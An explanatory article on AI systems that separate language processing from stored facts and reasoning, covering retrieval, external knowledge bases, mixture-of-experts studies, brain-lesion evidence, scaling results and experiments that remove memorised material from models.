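# AI systems that keep language processing separate from stored knowledge and reasoning

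## What does it mean to separate language from knowledge and reasoning?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large ones. A single network interprets a question, recalls the relevant facts, works out what follows from them and words the reply. Engineers once gave these jobs to different programs, and some researchers want to divide them again. In their designs, a language model reads and writes, while the facts are stored outside it in a database or something similar. Some designs also use a separate program for reasoning. Proponents expect such systems to be smaller and more reliable than one network that does everything, and some also see them as a route to more general AI.

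### The basic terms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its neural network assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probabilities depend on the input and on the network's weights (or parameters), which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them. The training program runs the network on an enormous amount of real text, repeatedly checking the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next and adjusting the weights slightly to make that token more probable.

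Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(token i | all earlier tokens) )

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, the same as if it were picking at random from ten options.

This training procedure does not distinguish facts from grammar. In the sentence "Uppsala University dates from 1477", knowing English is enough to predict that a year, a century or a period will follow "dates from", but predicting 1477 requires knowing the fact. Training rewards both kinds of prediction by the same measure, so the same weights come to hold both grammar and facts. The facts that a model can produce without an outside source are its knowledge in the weights, which many papers call parametric knowledge.

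The knowledge in a language model's parameters behaves differently from the contents of a database. A database would use the same entry to answer "What is the capital of France?" and to complete "The capital of France is". *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) examined four language models on five datasets and found that a fact is intertwined in the parameters with the way of asking for it, so a model can have a fact for one kind of task and lack it for another. In the slides *Knowledge-Based Language Models*, the computer scientist Fabian Suchanek gives the example of a chatbot that agreed that Elvis Presley had died, then gave no definite answer when asked whether he was alive.

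A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Knowledge-Based Language Models*, a 2024 white paper from the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, Suchanek and Holzenberger describe telling ChatGPT that Suchanek had won an award for work on bacterial infections. ChatGPT responded with an elaborate account of this work, which does not exist.

An external store is any collection of facts kept outside a model's weights, where the model or another program can query them. Some stores hold plain documents, while others hold structured facts, usually as triples of subject, relation and value, such as (Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769). A large set of triples forms a knowledge base. Suchanek and Luu (2023), in *Knowledge Bases and Language Models*, describe it as a graph whose nodes are entities, such as people or aircraft parts, and whose labelled edges are the relations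 between them. A knowledge base can also contain rules, such as that every person has a birth date, or that any component of an aircraft part is also part of the aircraft.

A language model can draw on a store by lookup, in which it sends a query while writing and the system inserts the result into its text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program instead finds documents that resemble the user's question and places them in the prompt, the text the model reads before it begins to answer.

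### One question in three systems

To answer a factual question, a system has to turn the words into a query, store the facts, draw any necessary conclusions, and turn the result back into words. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a pipeline that gives most of these jobs to different parts. A small language model extracts a subject and a relation from the question. A fixed function converts the pair into a key. A database returns the fact stored under that key, or a signal that there is none, and a larger language model words the answer. The larger model also draws any conclusions, so the pipeline separates facts from language but leaves reasoning in the language model.

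The gap matters for a question like "Which of these two universities is older?", because answering it requires comparing their founding dates. For example, Uppsala University dates from 1477 and the University of Copenhagen from 1479.

An ordinary language model passes the question through its layers and produces probabilities for the first token of a reply. If it answers immediately, neither date appears in readable form. The model can write out its working first, which shows both dates, but they still come from its weights. An error of three years in the wrong direction would reverse the answer without making the sentence less fluent.

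With RAG, a search program adds passages about the two universities to the prompt. If the passages contain the dates, the model can compare them and reply. But the comparison still happens inside the network, and the network still has its own version of both dates in its weights. A model may ignore the retrieved text or add things that the text does not contain. *KARLA* (2026), which describes a different way to connect models to knowledge bases, reports this from its own experiments and earlier ones.

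A model that only translates turns the question into a formal query instead of answering it. The query looks up the founding years of Uppsala University and the University of Copenhagen and returns the university with the earlier year. A database supplies 1477 and 1479, an ordinary program compares them, and the model puts the result into a sentence. If the database lacks one of the dates, the program can report that, whereas a language model answering on its own might guess.

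Translation can still introduce mistakes. Suchanek and Luu point out that hundreds of authors have the name John Smith, and that a question about the date of a film may concern its release or tonight's showing at the local cinema. "Older" is also ambiguous, since a store may list one year for a university's charter and another for its first teaching. A program that receives the wrong pair of dates can return a wrong answer even though it compares them correctly.

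### Four degrees of separation

The designs below are listed from least to most separation, but the order is rough because they separate different things.

| Design | Source of the facts | What does the reasoning | What stays in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model with documents added | Documents in the prompt, and the weights | The language model | Language, facts and reasoning skill |
| Model trained not to memorise facts | Lookups in an external store | The language model | Language, general knowledge and reasoning skill |
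| Fact memory set apart inside the network | Tables of trained numbers beside the main network, and the main network | The main network | All of it, with many of the facts in a part that engineers can point to |
| Language model as interface to a reasoner | An external store | A separate program | Language, and the knowledge that translation needs |

RAG changes a model's input but not its weights. Developers can therefore add it to any existing model, and the model stays the same size.

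Designers have to change how a model is trained to keep facts out of its weights. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) skip the tokens that state a fact during training and teach the model to look the fact up. Later work calls models trained this way limited memory language models. The researchers had to decide what counts as a fact, and they use a sentence about Napoleon's birth as an example. The model should keep common knowledge, which applies to everyone, such as that Napoleon had a mother who gave birth to him at some place and time. The date, the town of Ajaccio and the name Letizia Bonaparte are specific knowledge, useful in few other contexts, and go to an external store. *ExplicitLM* (2025) draws a similar line. Grammar and word associations are hard to state formally and belong in the network, while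 the height of the Eiffel Tower is plainly true or false and can go into a memory that people can edit. Less clear cases require judgement, and a model built this way still contains a good deal of knowledge about the world.

Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, contrast this kind of training with RAG, which adds outside text but leaves the knowledge in the weights largely intact, and with memories that a network learns for itself. One such memory is Engram, a design by the Chinese company DeepSeek that Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. It attaches large tables to a language model, and the last few tokens of the text determine which rows the model reads. The rows contain vectors, which are lists of numbers that training adjusts like any other weights. Feldman and colleagues object to such memories because nobody can read a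 founding date from the vectors or type in a new one.

The tables nevertheless hold many facts. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set the tables of one DeepSeek model to zero and tested it on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things. Its accuracy fell by 36.8 percentage points, a loss of more than two thirds. The answers were still well formed but often factually wrong. Since the model kept a little under a third of its accuracy, the main network presumably stores some facts too.

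In the strictest form of separation, a language model serves only as the interface to a reasoner. MRKL, a 2022 design from the company AI21 Labs, takes a similar approach by sending parts of a question to specialist programs, and the researcher Eric Drexler has proposed a related division. Even a model that only translates questions into queries needs some knowledge. It has to recognise "the university in the Danish capital" as the University of Copenhagen before it can write a query. Developers also tend to use an existing general model as the translator, as *Facts as First Class Objects* does with two versions of Claude. Such a model still has facts and reasoning skill in its weights, but the system relies on them less.

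### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models already use different parts for different tokens, but those parts aren't designed to separate language from knowledge and reasoning. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains parallel sub-networks called experts, typically between 8 and 128, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. Because only a fraction of the weights is used for any one token, designers can enlarge the model without a matching rise in the computation needed to run it. Cheng and colleagues describe this as the standard design for leading models. Designers don't assign grammar to one expert and history to another. The router and the experts learn together, from the same next-token training as the rest of the model.

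Researchers disagree about what the experts end up doing. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found, for each expert in a layer of the open model gpt-oss-20b, the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They sorted the features of all the experts into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert covered a single subject, all 20 of its features would be in one group. An expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 if assigned at random. So the experts have some coherence, but each covers many unrelated things.

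One likely cause is a penalty that developers usually add during training to push the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts. A single document mostly stays on one subject, so when a training batch contains few documents, the router has to scatter each subject over many experts.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues instead that experts perform narrow, identifiable tasks. Experts in early layers handle the forms of words, those in middle layers handle syntax, deeper ones handle knowledge of a subject, such as legal citations, and late ones handle formatting. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile the two accounts by looking at single neurons within the experts. In six models, they selected the 6.25 per cent of neurons that contributed most to a given kind of text, such as medicine,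 mathematics or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared only 15 to 24 per cent. The neurons for one subject were in experts that also served other subjects, though the router sent more of a subject's text to the experts with many of its neurons.

Even if *The Expert Strikes Back* is right in this dispute, researchers discovered the roles it describes only after training. An expert that supplies legal citations stores them in its weights, where they are no easier for a person to read or correct than in any other network.

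### From database front ends to the 2024 white paper

Programs separated language from facts long before language models combined them. In the early 1960s, *Baseball*, by Green, Wolf and colleagues, described a program that took questions in ordinary English from punched cards. It looked up the words in a dictionary, analysed the syntax and reduced the question to a list of attributes, some with values and some with blanks. Then it searched its data for a match and printed the answer. *Practical Approach to Knowledge-based Question Answering with Natural Language Understanding* (2007) classes the program as a front end to a database, along with LIFER, which answered questions about US navy ships, and LUNAR, which answered questions about moon rocks.

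LUNAR came close to the modern interface design. Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, explains that a grammar and a set of interpretation rules turned each English question into a small disposable program, which a separate component ran on a table of 13,000 chemical analyses. A geologist could ask about aluminium in high-alkali rocks without knowing the database's codes for either. People could phrase their questions as they liked, but could ask only about the contents of the database. In a 1971 demonstration, LUNAR answered 78 per cent of the questions correctly. Another 12 per cent failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and 10 per cent because of real problems with parsing or interpretation. These figures exclude comparatives, which LUNAR could not yet handle.

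In these systems the database worked well, but understanding language was the bottleneck. According to the 2007 account, this difficulty led the field, from the late 1970s, to combine a shallower analysis of language with searches through documents. That approach is recognisably an ancestor of RAG. Large language models removed much of the bottleneck, but they also came with many facts already in them, which raised the question of whether they should be the source of those facts at all. Suchanek and Luu mention the view that they should not, and compare a model's use of a database to a person's use of an address book, since few people learn all their friends' phone numbers by heart.

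Suchanek and Holzenberger turned this into a research programme in their white paper of April 2024. They start from the faults of language models, which do unpredictably badly on rare entities and change their answers with the wording or language of the question. Users can trick them into revealing private data or producing offensive text. Some of their answers are wrong but read as convincingly as the right ones, with nothing to distinguish them. The white paper attributes these faults to how the models work. They learn from what people write, which may not be true, and they learn by generalising, which makes them poor at memorising. Their outputs are probabilistic, but a list of aircraft parts needs a definite yes or no. Nobody can list the facts in a model, trace one to its source or guarantee that a correction will hold. Suchanek told I'MTech, the research news site of the Institut Mines-Télécom,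 that if a manufacturer replaces one screw in an aircraft, it is hard to make a model forget the old one.

Suchanek and Holzenberger call these weaknesses fundamental and expect them to persist even with more training or larger models. The white paper is a project proposal and reports no experiments. Its stronger complaint is that nobody can list a model's facts or trace their sources, which follows from the way weights store them. The complaint about probability seems weaker. Suchanek and Luu observe that a model that is 99 per cent certain about each part would still miss thousands of parts in an aircraft with millions. That is a fair objection to an error rate of 1 per cent, but error rates can fall.

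The white paper proposes two remedies. The first is to supply the model with facts. The system translates the user's question into a database query, retrieves the data and has the model express the result. This translation is easy for simple questions but hard for those that combine several sources, such as a request for all employees who work in a city with no public transport. The second remedy is to check the model's output by comparing each statement with the data and any applicable regulations. According to the white paper, the reasoning in this check must take place outside the language model, for instance in a theorem prover, because an imperfect system cannot certify its own correctness. The white paper also acknowledges that neither remedy helps if the database is outdated or wrong.

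### What separation is for

One of two recurring arguments for separation is that storing facts in a network takes up weights, which require memory and computation. If an external store holds the facts, a much smaller network should be able to handle the language.

The reliability argument for separation is that a knowledge store gives the same answer to the same query, and that people can read its entries, correct them and trace them to a source. A system that takes its facts from such a store should make fewer false statements, and its owners should be able to find and fix the remaining errors.

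These arguments lead to different designs. Reliability may require only that the answer come from the store, whatever else the weights contain, so RAG or a translator built on an ordinary large model could be enough. Saving space requires keeping the facts out of the weights, which means training the model differently. Suchanek and Holzenberger claim both benefits, but they also want to treat the language model as a black box so that their methods work on closed commercial models. Using a model that way doesn't make it any smaller.

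The case for greater generality is less settled, partly because people who separate facts from language disagree about where reasoning should go. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) leave it with the language model. Their framework, CoALA, describes agents, systems that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. A CoALA agent has a working memory for the current task and long-term memories for past experiences, facts about the world and procedures. In each round of a loop, the model can retrieve information from long-term memory, reason about what is in working memory, and propose and compare actions. The agent then carries one out. To answer the question about the universities, the agent would fetch both dates from its memory for facts, and the language model would compare them. Ordinary program code runs the loop, but the language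 model largely controls what happens in it, whereas in LUNAR's descendants the model would only translate.

Sumers and colleagues have a historical reason for this choice. Older agent designs such as Soar also kept facts, experiences and procedures in separate memories, and they used explicit rules to reason. But they worked only in domains that logical statements could describe, and people had to write many of the rules in advance. A language model accepts any text and has learned from its training what usually follows from what. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge, however, that its billions of parameters are opaque and its behaviour is harder to analyse and control.

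One AI system is more general than another if it can do a wider range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, without its builders having to add new rules or components for each. By that standard, storing many facts does not make a system general, nor does reasoning flawlessly about only one kind of problem. CoALA's stated aim is "language-based general intelligence", and its language model supplies the flexibility that Soar's rules lacked. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy uses the term "cognitive core" for a small model that keeps reasoning skill but gives up most memorised facts. Such a model would count as general if it could get what it needed for each new task from outside sources.

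## Do language, knowledge and reasoning come apart in brains and in trained networks?

All the designs described so far assume that language, factual knowledge and reasoning can be separated without ruining any of them. Researchers can check this assumption by studying people with brain injuries, which sometimes destroy one ability and spare the rest. In trained networks, they can measure how fast each ability grows as models get larger, or delete part of a network and see what stops working.

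### The argument from the brain

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, make the best-known case for separation on these grounds. Their argument has four steps:

1. Knowing the rules and patterns of a language is a different ability from using the language to get things done in the world.
2. The human brain handles these abilities in different networks.
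3. Next-token training gives a model near-human command of the rules, but only a patchy ability to use language.
4. A model that uses language as people do will therefore probably need specialised parts.

Formal competence is command of a language's rules, and functional competence is the ability to use the language. Formal competence includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, and that "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are", not "is". Functional competence draws on four capacities that are not specific to language: logical and mathematical reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds, and working out what other people think and intend. Formal competence is enough to reject "Uppsala University is more older" as ungrammatical, but judging whether Uppsala is older than the University of Copenhagen takes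 functional competence.

The evidence for separate brain networks comes partly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity across the brain. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) describe the usual method in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Volunteers in the scanner read well-formed sentences and then lists of non-words. The regions that respond more strongly to the sentences make up the language network, which lies mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Researchers then give volunteers other tasks and check whether the same regions respond.

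According to the review by Mahowald and colleagues, the brain's language regions respond when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code, listen to music or think about other people's beliefs. Logic, mathematics and code engage a different set of regions, the multiple demand network, even when the problem is stated in words.

Brain imaging shows where activity occurs during a task, but patients provide better evidence of whether the task depends on that activity. People with global aphasia, usually after a stroke, can neither produce nor understand more than a handful of words. Some of them still have the knowledge and reasoning to play chess, solve arithmetic problems, work out cause and effect and handle complicated social situations. Semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, has roughly the opposite effect. Patients go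 on speaking, but they fail at tasks that require knowledge of the world, such as identifying the usual color of a pumpkin, even when the test uses pictures.

Some neuroscientists dispute this account. Hanna and colleagues cite Murphy and Woolnough, who think it relies too heavily on fMRI, and Forkel and Hagoort, who question whether formal and functional language use can be separated at all.

The evidence also concerns adults. A chess player with global aphasia, for example, had used language for decades before the stroke. Mahowald and colleagues point out that babies learn new categories more easily when they hear names for them, and that children who gain access to language late also develop social reasoning late. Abilities that work separately from language in adults may therefore have needed language to develop. This matters for language models because they get most of their knowledge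 about the world from text.

### From brains to machines

The claim about patchy performance has held up least well. As evidence of formal skill, Mahowald and colleagues cite BLiMP, a test made of pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. A model passes an item if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. One model scored 86 per cent after training on about as much language as a child might hear, compared with 89 per cent for people. On functional tasks, they report that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones, and that GPT-4 failed on multiplication and addition with many digits. Leading models now handle far harder mathematics. Hanna and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in reasoning to intensive further training of the same kind of network. If they are right, a network can improve a great deal at functional tasks without being designed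 to have separate parts, and the gap in performance is no longer much reason to divide it.

The conclusion also applies only to models that use language as people do. Mahowald and colleagues speculate that such models need separate mechanisms, but they accept that a system without the brain's divisions could in theory behave in the same way. A computer does not share the brain's limits on size, energy or wiring, so it may not need the same divisions.

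Mahowald and colleagues describe two ways for a model to develop specialised parts. Under architectural modularity, engineers build the parts separately and connect them, as when a language model translates a question into code for another program to run. Under emergent modularity, engineers train a single network and the parts form during training, perhaps because the design encourages it. Mahowald and colleagues give mixture-of-experts models as one example of emergent modularity, but the disagreement over what experts do shows that the resulting parts need not match people's ideas of language or knowledge.

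They think building in the division is the safest route to humanlike use of language. The brain evidence doesn't obviously support that preference. It concerns how adult brains divide the work, not how the division arises, and an engineer might reproduce it either by building it in or by letting it develop during training. No part of the brain resembles a table of triples or a theorem prover. All of its networks consist of neurons that learn, and they constantly exchange information. If anything, this is more like specialised regions within a trained network than a small model in front of a database. The case for the database has to rest on its practical advantages, such as letting people read and correct the facts.

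*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held in August 2025. In a statement for the workshop, the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, one of Mahowald's co-authors, wrote that her group had established that the language network is dissociated from knowledge and reasoning. The report still lists how separate language and reasoning need to be in AI among its open questions.

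### Looking for a language network in trained models

Hanna and colleagues looked for emergent modularity that might already exist in ordinary language models, testing five models on five formal tasks and five functional ones. For each task, they identified a circuit, the smallest set of components and connections that can do the task without the rest of the network.

To test a circuit for subject-verb agreement, researchers could give the model "The keys on the cabinet", where the next word should be "are". They would then replace all activity outside the circuit with activity recorded from "The key on the cabinet", where the next word should be "is". If the model still predicts "are", the circuit is enough to make the verb agree with the subject.

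Formal and functional circuits shared few components, as the brain analogy would predict. But the circuits for different formal tasks also shared few components with one another, so the models contained no single language network. A division between formal and functional tasks appeared when the researchers tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. Circuits did better on other tasks of the same type than on tasks of the other type. The models seem to have related mechanisms for grammar that are spread across different components.

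There is more sharing within a smaller area of grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports an experiment that removed the 0.5 per cent of a model's units (single elements of the network's activity) most involved in grammatical tests. The model's BLiMP score fell by an average of 5.34 per cent, compared with 0.97 per cent when the same number of random units was removed. When 5 per cent of units were removed, the score fell by 15.17 per cent for the selected units and 12.72 per cent for random ones. A small set of units therefore matters especially to grammar, but grammar also depends on much of the rest of the network.

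In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues took the method neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language network and applied it to language models. Removing the units it identified seriously impaired the models on linguistic tasks, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025).

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) extends the analogy with patients by describing an attempt to give models aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia retelling Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. They then disabled attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, until the classifier judged a model's own story to be aphasic. This worked for 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia. Some of the damaged models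 produced broken grammar, as in Broca's aphasia, and others produced fluent but irrelevant text, as in Wernicke's.

However, the sets of heads behind the different types overlapped substantially. The search continued until it found damage that produced the desired symptoms, so its success doesn't show that those heads serve only that function. The same study cites Roll and colleagues, who concluded that the errors of damaged models do not really resemble human aphasia.

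Differences in a network's activity between reasoning problems and factual questions may also reflect the wording of the questions rather than separate mechanisms. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) could tell the two kinds of question apart almost perfectly by measuring a small model's activity along a single direction. But a classifier that saw only the words of the questions did nearly as well, with 96 per cent accuracy. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, and a network could represent that difference while processing both with the same machinery.

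### Which abilities grow with size?

Another approach is to compare models of different sizes. If language needs a much smaller network than facts do, small models should already be good at language, and larger models should mainly be better at recalling facts. Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) tested this in *Towards Fundamental Language Models* on 23 models from seven families, with between 135 million and about 33 billion parameters. They wanted to support the idea of a "Fundamental Language Model", a compact model that is good at language and gets its facts from external sources.

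They measured three abilities:

- Linguistic competence covered word meaning, grammar and sentence meaning. The tests included BLiMP, and others asked whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions mean the same thing.
- External factual knowledge meant using information in a passage supplied with the question.
- Internal factual knowledge meant answering from the weights alone, on the quiz collection TriviaQA and on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

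The researchers fitted a straight line to each set of scores, which run from 0 to 1, against the logarithm of model size. The slope was 0.059 for internal factual knowledge and 0.029 for linguistic competence. If these are natural logarithms, as seems likely from the scores, a tenfold increase in size adds about 0.14 to the factual knowledge score and 0.07 to the linguistic competence score. Size also explained over 80 per cent of the variation between models in factual knowledge, but only about half of the variation in linguistic competence.

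These averages hide a more interesting pattern. The OLMo-2 family shows it well, because its four models come from the same developer:

| Parameters | Grammar (BLiMP) | Sentence meaning | Quiz recall (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| 7.3 billion | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 13.7 billion | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 32.2 billion | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Grammar did not improve, while quiz recall nearly doubled. Even the smallest model studied, with 135 million parameters, scored 0.79 on grammar. Sentence meaning fell between the two and improved up to about 7 billion parameters, but very little after that. Judging whether one sentence follows from another takes some reasoning and often some knowledge, so it isn't surprising that it needs a larger network than grammar. The claim that language needs only a small network is well supported for grammar, but less so for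 understanding.

Two of the other measures are harder to interpret. On the test of word meaning, 12 of the 23 models scored within two points of the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the test hardly distinguishes between model sizes. Collado-Montañez and colleagues also conclude that models stop getting better at using supplied information beyond a certain size, but one test with odd scores, MultiRC, contributes heavily to that result. MultiRC asks questions about short paragraphs, and the largest Qwen model scored 0.14 on it, while the smallest model in the study scored 0.56. Without MultiRC, that Qwen model's average for using supplied information rises from 0.70 to 0.84.

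A more basic limit is that all 23 models learned facts and language together, so the study doesn't show whether a model could understand language without learning any facts. It shows only that a small model can have good grammar and poor recall. Quiz scores also don't measure how much room the facts take up in the weights; measuring that would take a different kind of experiment.

### Removing what a model has memorised

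In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to remove memorised material from a trained model. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Goodfire's plainer account of the work, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, connects it to Karpathy's idea of a cognitive core.

Their method starts from the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. For a language model it is the logarithm of perplexity. After training, a small change to the weights usually makes the loss slightly worse, but some changes do more harm than others. If w stands for all the weights, d for a direction in which to change them and ε for a small step, then near the end of training

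L(w + εd) ≈ L(w) + ½ ε² · dᵀHd

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The quantity dᵀHd is the curvature in direction d. High curvature means that a small step does a lot of damage, and low curvature means that it does little.

Earlier research found that the loss on a single memorised passage has high curvature, because a slight change to the right weights is enough to spoil the recitation. When the loss is averaged over many texts, those same weights show low curvature, because almost no other text uses them and changing them barely affects the average. Weights that many texts use, such as those for grammar, affect the average much more, so low average curvature is a sign that weights are used narrowly.

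The full matrix H is far too large to compute, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. They edited OLMo-2 7B as follows:

1. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text. For each weight matrix they recorded the signals coming in and the gradients at its output, which indicate how the loss would respond to a change there.
2. From these records they computed two sets of directions, one for inputs and one for outputs, each with a number for its strength. Pairing an output direction of strength λ with an input direction of strength μ gives a component of the weight matrix with an estimated curvature of λμ.
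3. They ranked the components by curvature and kept the highest until these made up 60 per cent of the total.
4. They set the remaining components to zero. They did this only in layers 23, 24 and 25, and only in two of the three matrices in each layer's feed-forward block, the part that processes each token position separately.

Before the edit, the model could complete almost all of a set of passages it had memorised from its training data. Afterwards it completed 3.4 per cent of them exactly. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit did some general damage too. The effect on other tasks varied widely:

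| Type of task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Factual questions without a source (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Factual questions with a source supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The comparison between closed-book and open-book questions is the most useful for designers of separated systems. On TriviaQA, editing the model lowered its score from 0.78 to 0.65 when it had to answer from its weights, but only from 0.76 to 0.72 when it had the relevant Wikipedia page. The edited model had lost some facts but could still find them in a text, which is what a model with an external store needs to do. Its accuracy rose from 76 to 81 per cent on one logic test, which involved evaluating expressions built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not".

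To find out why the tasks differed, Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly each kind of input activated the components they had removed. Memorised passages, arithmetic and quiz questions activated these low-curvature components more than logic and open-book questions did, and the size of the difference roughly predicted the drop in score.

The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. This is probably because a fact that comes up often in training affects the loss on many texts, so the components that store it don't look narrow. At least about three quarters of the closed-book score survived the edit. Merullo and colleagues caution that memorised material may come back with further training.

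### Where does arithmetic belong?

In this experiment, the edit impaired arithmetic even more than factual recall, although most people would call arithmetic reasoning, or at least calculation. This makes it harder to draw a clean line between facts and reasoning. One of the test problems gives Seattle 20 sheep, Charleston four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse twice as many as Charleston. The edited model planned the solution correctly and wrote the same working as the original model, with 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse. Then it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

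Goodfire compares this to the way people rely on memorised multiplication tables. On that view, the model relies partly on recall to work out 20 + 80 + 160, and the edit deleted some of the sums it had memorised. Merullo and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that the model does calculate the answer, but with precise mechanisms that it uses for few texts. Low average curvature would not distinguish the two explanations, since it measures how widely a model uses some weights and not what they do.

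The weights divided into widely and narrowly used components, not into reasoning and facts. Logic was grouped with common facts, and arithmetic with rare facts. Accuracy at counting objects also fell, from 62 to 40 per cent.

A separated system can cope with this, but it needs more than a store of facts. Suppose the question about the two universities becomes "How many years older is Uppsala?" A model that had lost its narrow components could fetch 1477 and 1479 from a database and still subtract them wrongly. Its designers could give it a calculator, but they would also have to find out which other skills depend on the discarded weights and supply something for each.

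### Reasoning helps a model remember

In the curvature experiment, logical reasoning still worked after many facts were lost. Factual recall may depend more on reasoning than the reverse, because models also use reasoning to retrieve facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models that can either answer immediately or write out their reasoning first. They asked the models simple factual questions, most of which needed no step-by-step work, without access to a search engine. They allowed up to 100 attempts per question and recorded how often at least one was right, a measure called pass@k for k attempts.

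Reasoning improved every model's results on both sets of questions. For Qwen3-32B on one set, it nearly doubled the score when many attempts were allowed. Some facts were evidently stored in the weights, but the model could hardly ever recall them when it had to answer immediately. Reasoning helped no more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, so the benefit came mainly from better recall.

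Gekhman and colleagues found two causes. One is that a model does more computation when it writes more tokens, whatever the tokens are. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Compared with answering at once, this raised its accuracy on single attempts from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on the other. Longer filler helped only up to a point, and over many attempts filler never matched real reasoning.

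The other cause is that recalling related facts makes the target easier to recall. The model answered wrongly when it had to name the tenth king of Nepal at once, but when it could reason first, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. The researchers extracted facts like these from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with its reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

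Recall of this kind can also spread errors from the recalled facts to the answer. On one set of questions, the model answered 41.4 per cent correctly when all the facts in its reasoning were correct, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. Part of the gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

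These results make it harder to treat knowledge in the weights as a store that a reasoning component reads from. They also mean that a closed-book score depends on how much the model is allowed to write before it answers. Some facts that the curvature edit seemed to delete may only have become harder to retrieve.

A system with an external store can look up the tenth king of Nepal without retrieving the first nine, so it avoids those intermediate steps and the errors made in them. But it still has to form the right query, and a language model that stores few facts has fewer associations to help it do that.

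### Sentences that need world knowledge

Even understanding a question can require knowledge of the world. In 1960 the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the sentence "The box was in the pen" to argue that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. In his example, a child has been looking for a toy box, so "pen" must mean a playpen. English grammar also allows it to mean a writing pen, but readers rule this out because they know that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. A translator must choose between the two meanings if the target language has different words for them.

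The computer scientist Terry Winograd later gave the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers decide by using what they know about councils and demonstrations.

Understanding sentences like these takes both formal and functional competence. In Mahowald and colleagues' scheme, knowing that "pen" has two meanings is formal, while knowing the usual sizes of pens and boxes is functional. Collado-Montañez and colleagues count resolving ambiguity as part of linguistic competence, but they acknowledge that metaphors, cultural references and technical terms often require knowledge that is hard to separate from language. This is consistent with the evidence from patients,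 because damage can remove one ability and leave the other even though healthy people use both to understand a sentence.

In a separated system, the language model needs some knowledge to write a query, and that query can't supply it. The model could look up the sizes of pens and boxes first, but only if it had already detected a possible ambiguity.

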